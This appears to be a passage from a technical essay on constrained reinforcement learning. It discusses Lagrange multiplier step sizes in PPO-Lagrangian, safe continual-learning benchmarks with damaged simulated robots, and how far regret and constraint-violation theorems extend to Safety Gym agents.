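| 0.0005 | 0.05 | up to about 0.3 | 50 episodes |

Doubling both step sizes only speeds up the cycle, as in the tabular simulation. Raising only the multiplier's step size speeds up the cycle and shrinks the swings, as in the PID experiments.

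This follows from the equations for the robot, but it is a conjecture for the published experiments, because the tabular agent had five states and had to explore, and the neural agents differ from the robot in many other ways. Repeating the tabular simulation with separate rates would be a simple test.

Two equally speculative effects may also have contributed. The curvature of reward and cost can act as friction in a neural agent, while the robot has no such friction. The swings may also have become too small to see, since a swing of 3 or 4 would be hard to distinguish from noise when the standard error is nearly 14 per batch.

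The same noise may explain why the highest multiplier rates reduced the return. With an integral gain of 0.1, an error of 14 in the measured cost moves the multiplier by 1.4. If the multiplier starts at zero, this raises the weight on cost from 0 to 58% in one update, even if the true cost hasn't changed. With a gain of 0.001, the same error moves the multiplier by 0.014.

### When the environment changes

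Safety Gym rearranges its objects before every episode but always draws the layout from the same distribution, so the assumption of a fixed environment holds. The assumption is much less realistic for a machine that wears out or works in changing conditions.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose body or task changes during training. In one benchmark, a two-legged simulated cheetah must run no faster than about 3.2 metres per second. It goes through eight phases of a million steps each, losing or regaining its front or back leg between phases. A second benchmark damages an ant in the same way. In a third, a robot arm must perform everyday tasks without tipping over a coffee mug, and the task changes every 2 million steps.

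An agent in these tests must respect the limit for its current body and still remember how to behave safely with earlier ones. Coursey and colleagues found that existing methods generally failed to stay safe and avoid forgetting at the same time. They tried two versions of elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks, but these only partly eased the conflict.

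The tests are also easier than many real cases because the agents are told when a change occurs and the constraint is on expected cost, which allows occasional violations.

Tabular theory covers some changes, but not these. The bounds of Stradi and colleagues grow as $\sqrt{K} + C$, where $C$ adds up how far each episode's average rewards and costs are from a fixed reference. If the designer knows $C$, the algorithm enlarges its exploration bonuses accordingly. Otherwise, it runs several copies with different guesses for $C$ and learns which one to follow.

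However, the transition probabilities have to stay fixed, and a missing leg changes them. Even if the damage counted as a change in reward and cost, the cheetah is damaged in four of the eight phases. If such phases kept alternating, $C$ would grow in proportion to the number of episodes and the bound would be useless. Better analysis can't fully remove this problem. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2009 result showing that no algorithm can always keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than the number of episodes if rewards and constraints can change arbitrarily.

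### Ten thousand episodes against the bounds

A Safety Gym run of 10 million steps has 10,000 episodes and about 333 updates. The tabular algorithms update once per episode, so either number could stand for $K$. The next table shows the two growth rates for positive-part violation divided by $K$, ignoring constants. The last two rows are for Doggo, which trained for 100 million steps.

| $K$ | What it counts | $K^{0.93}/K$ | $\sqrt{K}/K$ |
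|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | Updates, Point and Car | 0.67 | 0.055 |
| 10,000 | Episodes, Point and Car | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| 1,667 | Updates, Doggo | 0.59 | 0.024 |
| 100,000 | Episodes, Doggo | 0.45 | 0.003 |

With the $K^{0.93}$ rate, the average violation per episode falls by only about half in 10,000 episodes. Reducing it to a tenth of its initial value would take about $10^{14}$ episodes, compared with 100 for the $\sqrt{K}$ rate.

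These figures only illustrate the scale and are not guarantees for any agent. The constant in the $K^{0.93}$ bound is far above 1. The theorem also requires a table, exploration bonuses and prescribed step sizes, and PPO-Lagrangian has none of these.

The constants in the $\sqrt{K}$ bounds also matter. The regret bound for OptPrimalDual-CMDP is informative only once $K$ exceeds $SANH^2$. Safety Gym's episodes have $H = 1{,}000$ steps, so the $H^2$ factor alone puts this threshold at a million episodes, a hundred times the number in the run. The numbers of states and actions raise it further.

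Many neural agents got close to the limit after a few hundred updates, far sooner than these bounds suggest. The bounds must hold for the worst possible problem of a given size, and the benchmark tasks are probably much easier.

### The nearest theorems for function approximation

Linear function approximation falls between a table and a neural network. The critic predicts future reward or cost as a weighted sum of fixed features. The number of weights doesn't depend on the number of states, so the method can handle continuous sensor readings. But changing one weight affects the prediction in many states at once, so the tabular proof doesn't apply.

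Müller and colleagues leave extending their bound on positive-part violation to function approximation as future work. They also mention a 2024 primal-dual algorithm whose bound doesn't let safe episodes offset violations in others, but its running time is exponential.

Research on actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy and a critic together, comes closer to PPO-Lagrangian. *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2023) studies what such methods achieve after a limited number of steps, whereas the proof by Tessler and colleagues covers only the limit of infinitely many steps. In the 2023 paper's setting, the agent runs without resets, and the constraint applies to its long-run average cost per step.

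The analysis assumes that every policy is ergodic, so the agent's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started. A walking robot that can fall over and never get up would violate this assumption. Safety Gym avoids the problem by starting a new episode every 1,000 steps, but then the constraint applies to an episode's total rather than a long-run average.

*Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) also includes a constrained algorithm with three timescales, with separate step sizes for the policy, the critic and the multiplier. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of each average cost and, like CPO, uses the Fisher information matrix. But it learns from one step of experience at a time, while PPO makes several passes over a batch of 30,000 steps.

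The last-iterate results from 2026 don't cover PPO-Lagrangian either. Lu and colleagues leave out exploration, and Tran and colleagues' guarantee depends on entropy regularisation and a suitable cap on the multiplier.

The theorems of Tessler and colleagues and of Paternain and colleagues still come closest to covering neural policies. The first requires a multiplier that changes slowly and a cost without bad local minima, and the second requires a nearly optimal policy for every value of the multiplier. Stooke and colleagues suggest that analyzing the whole learning process as a dynamical system could relax the slow-multiplier requirement. That analysis would also have to account for noisy batches, because a fast multiplier responds as strongly to noise as to a real change in cost.
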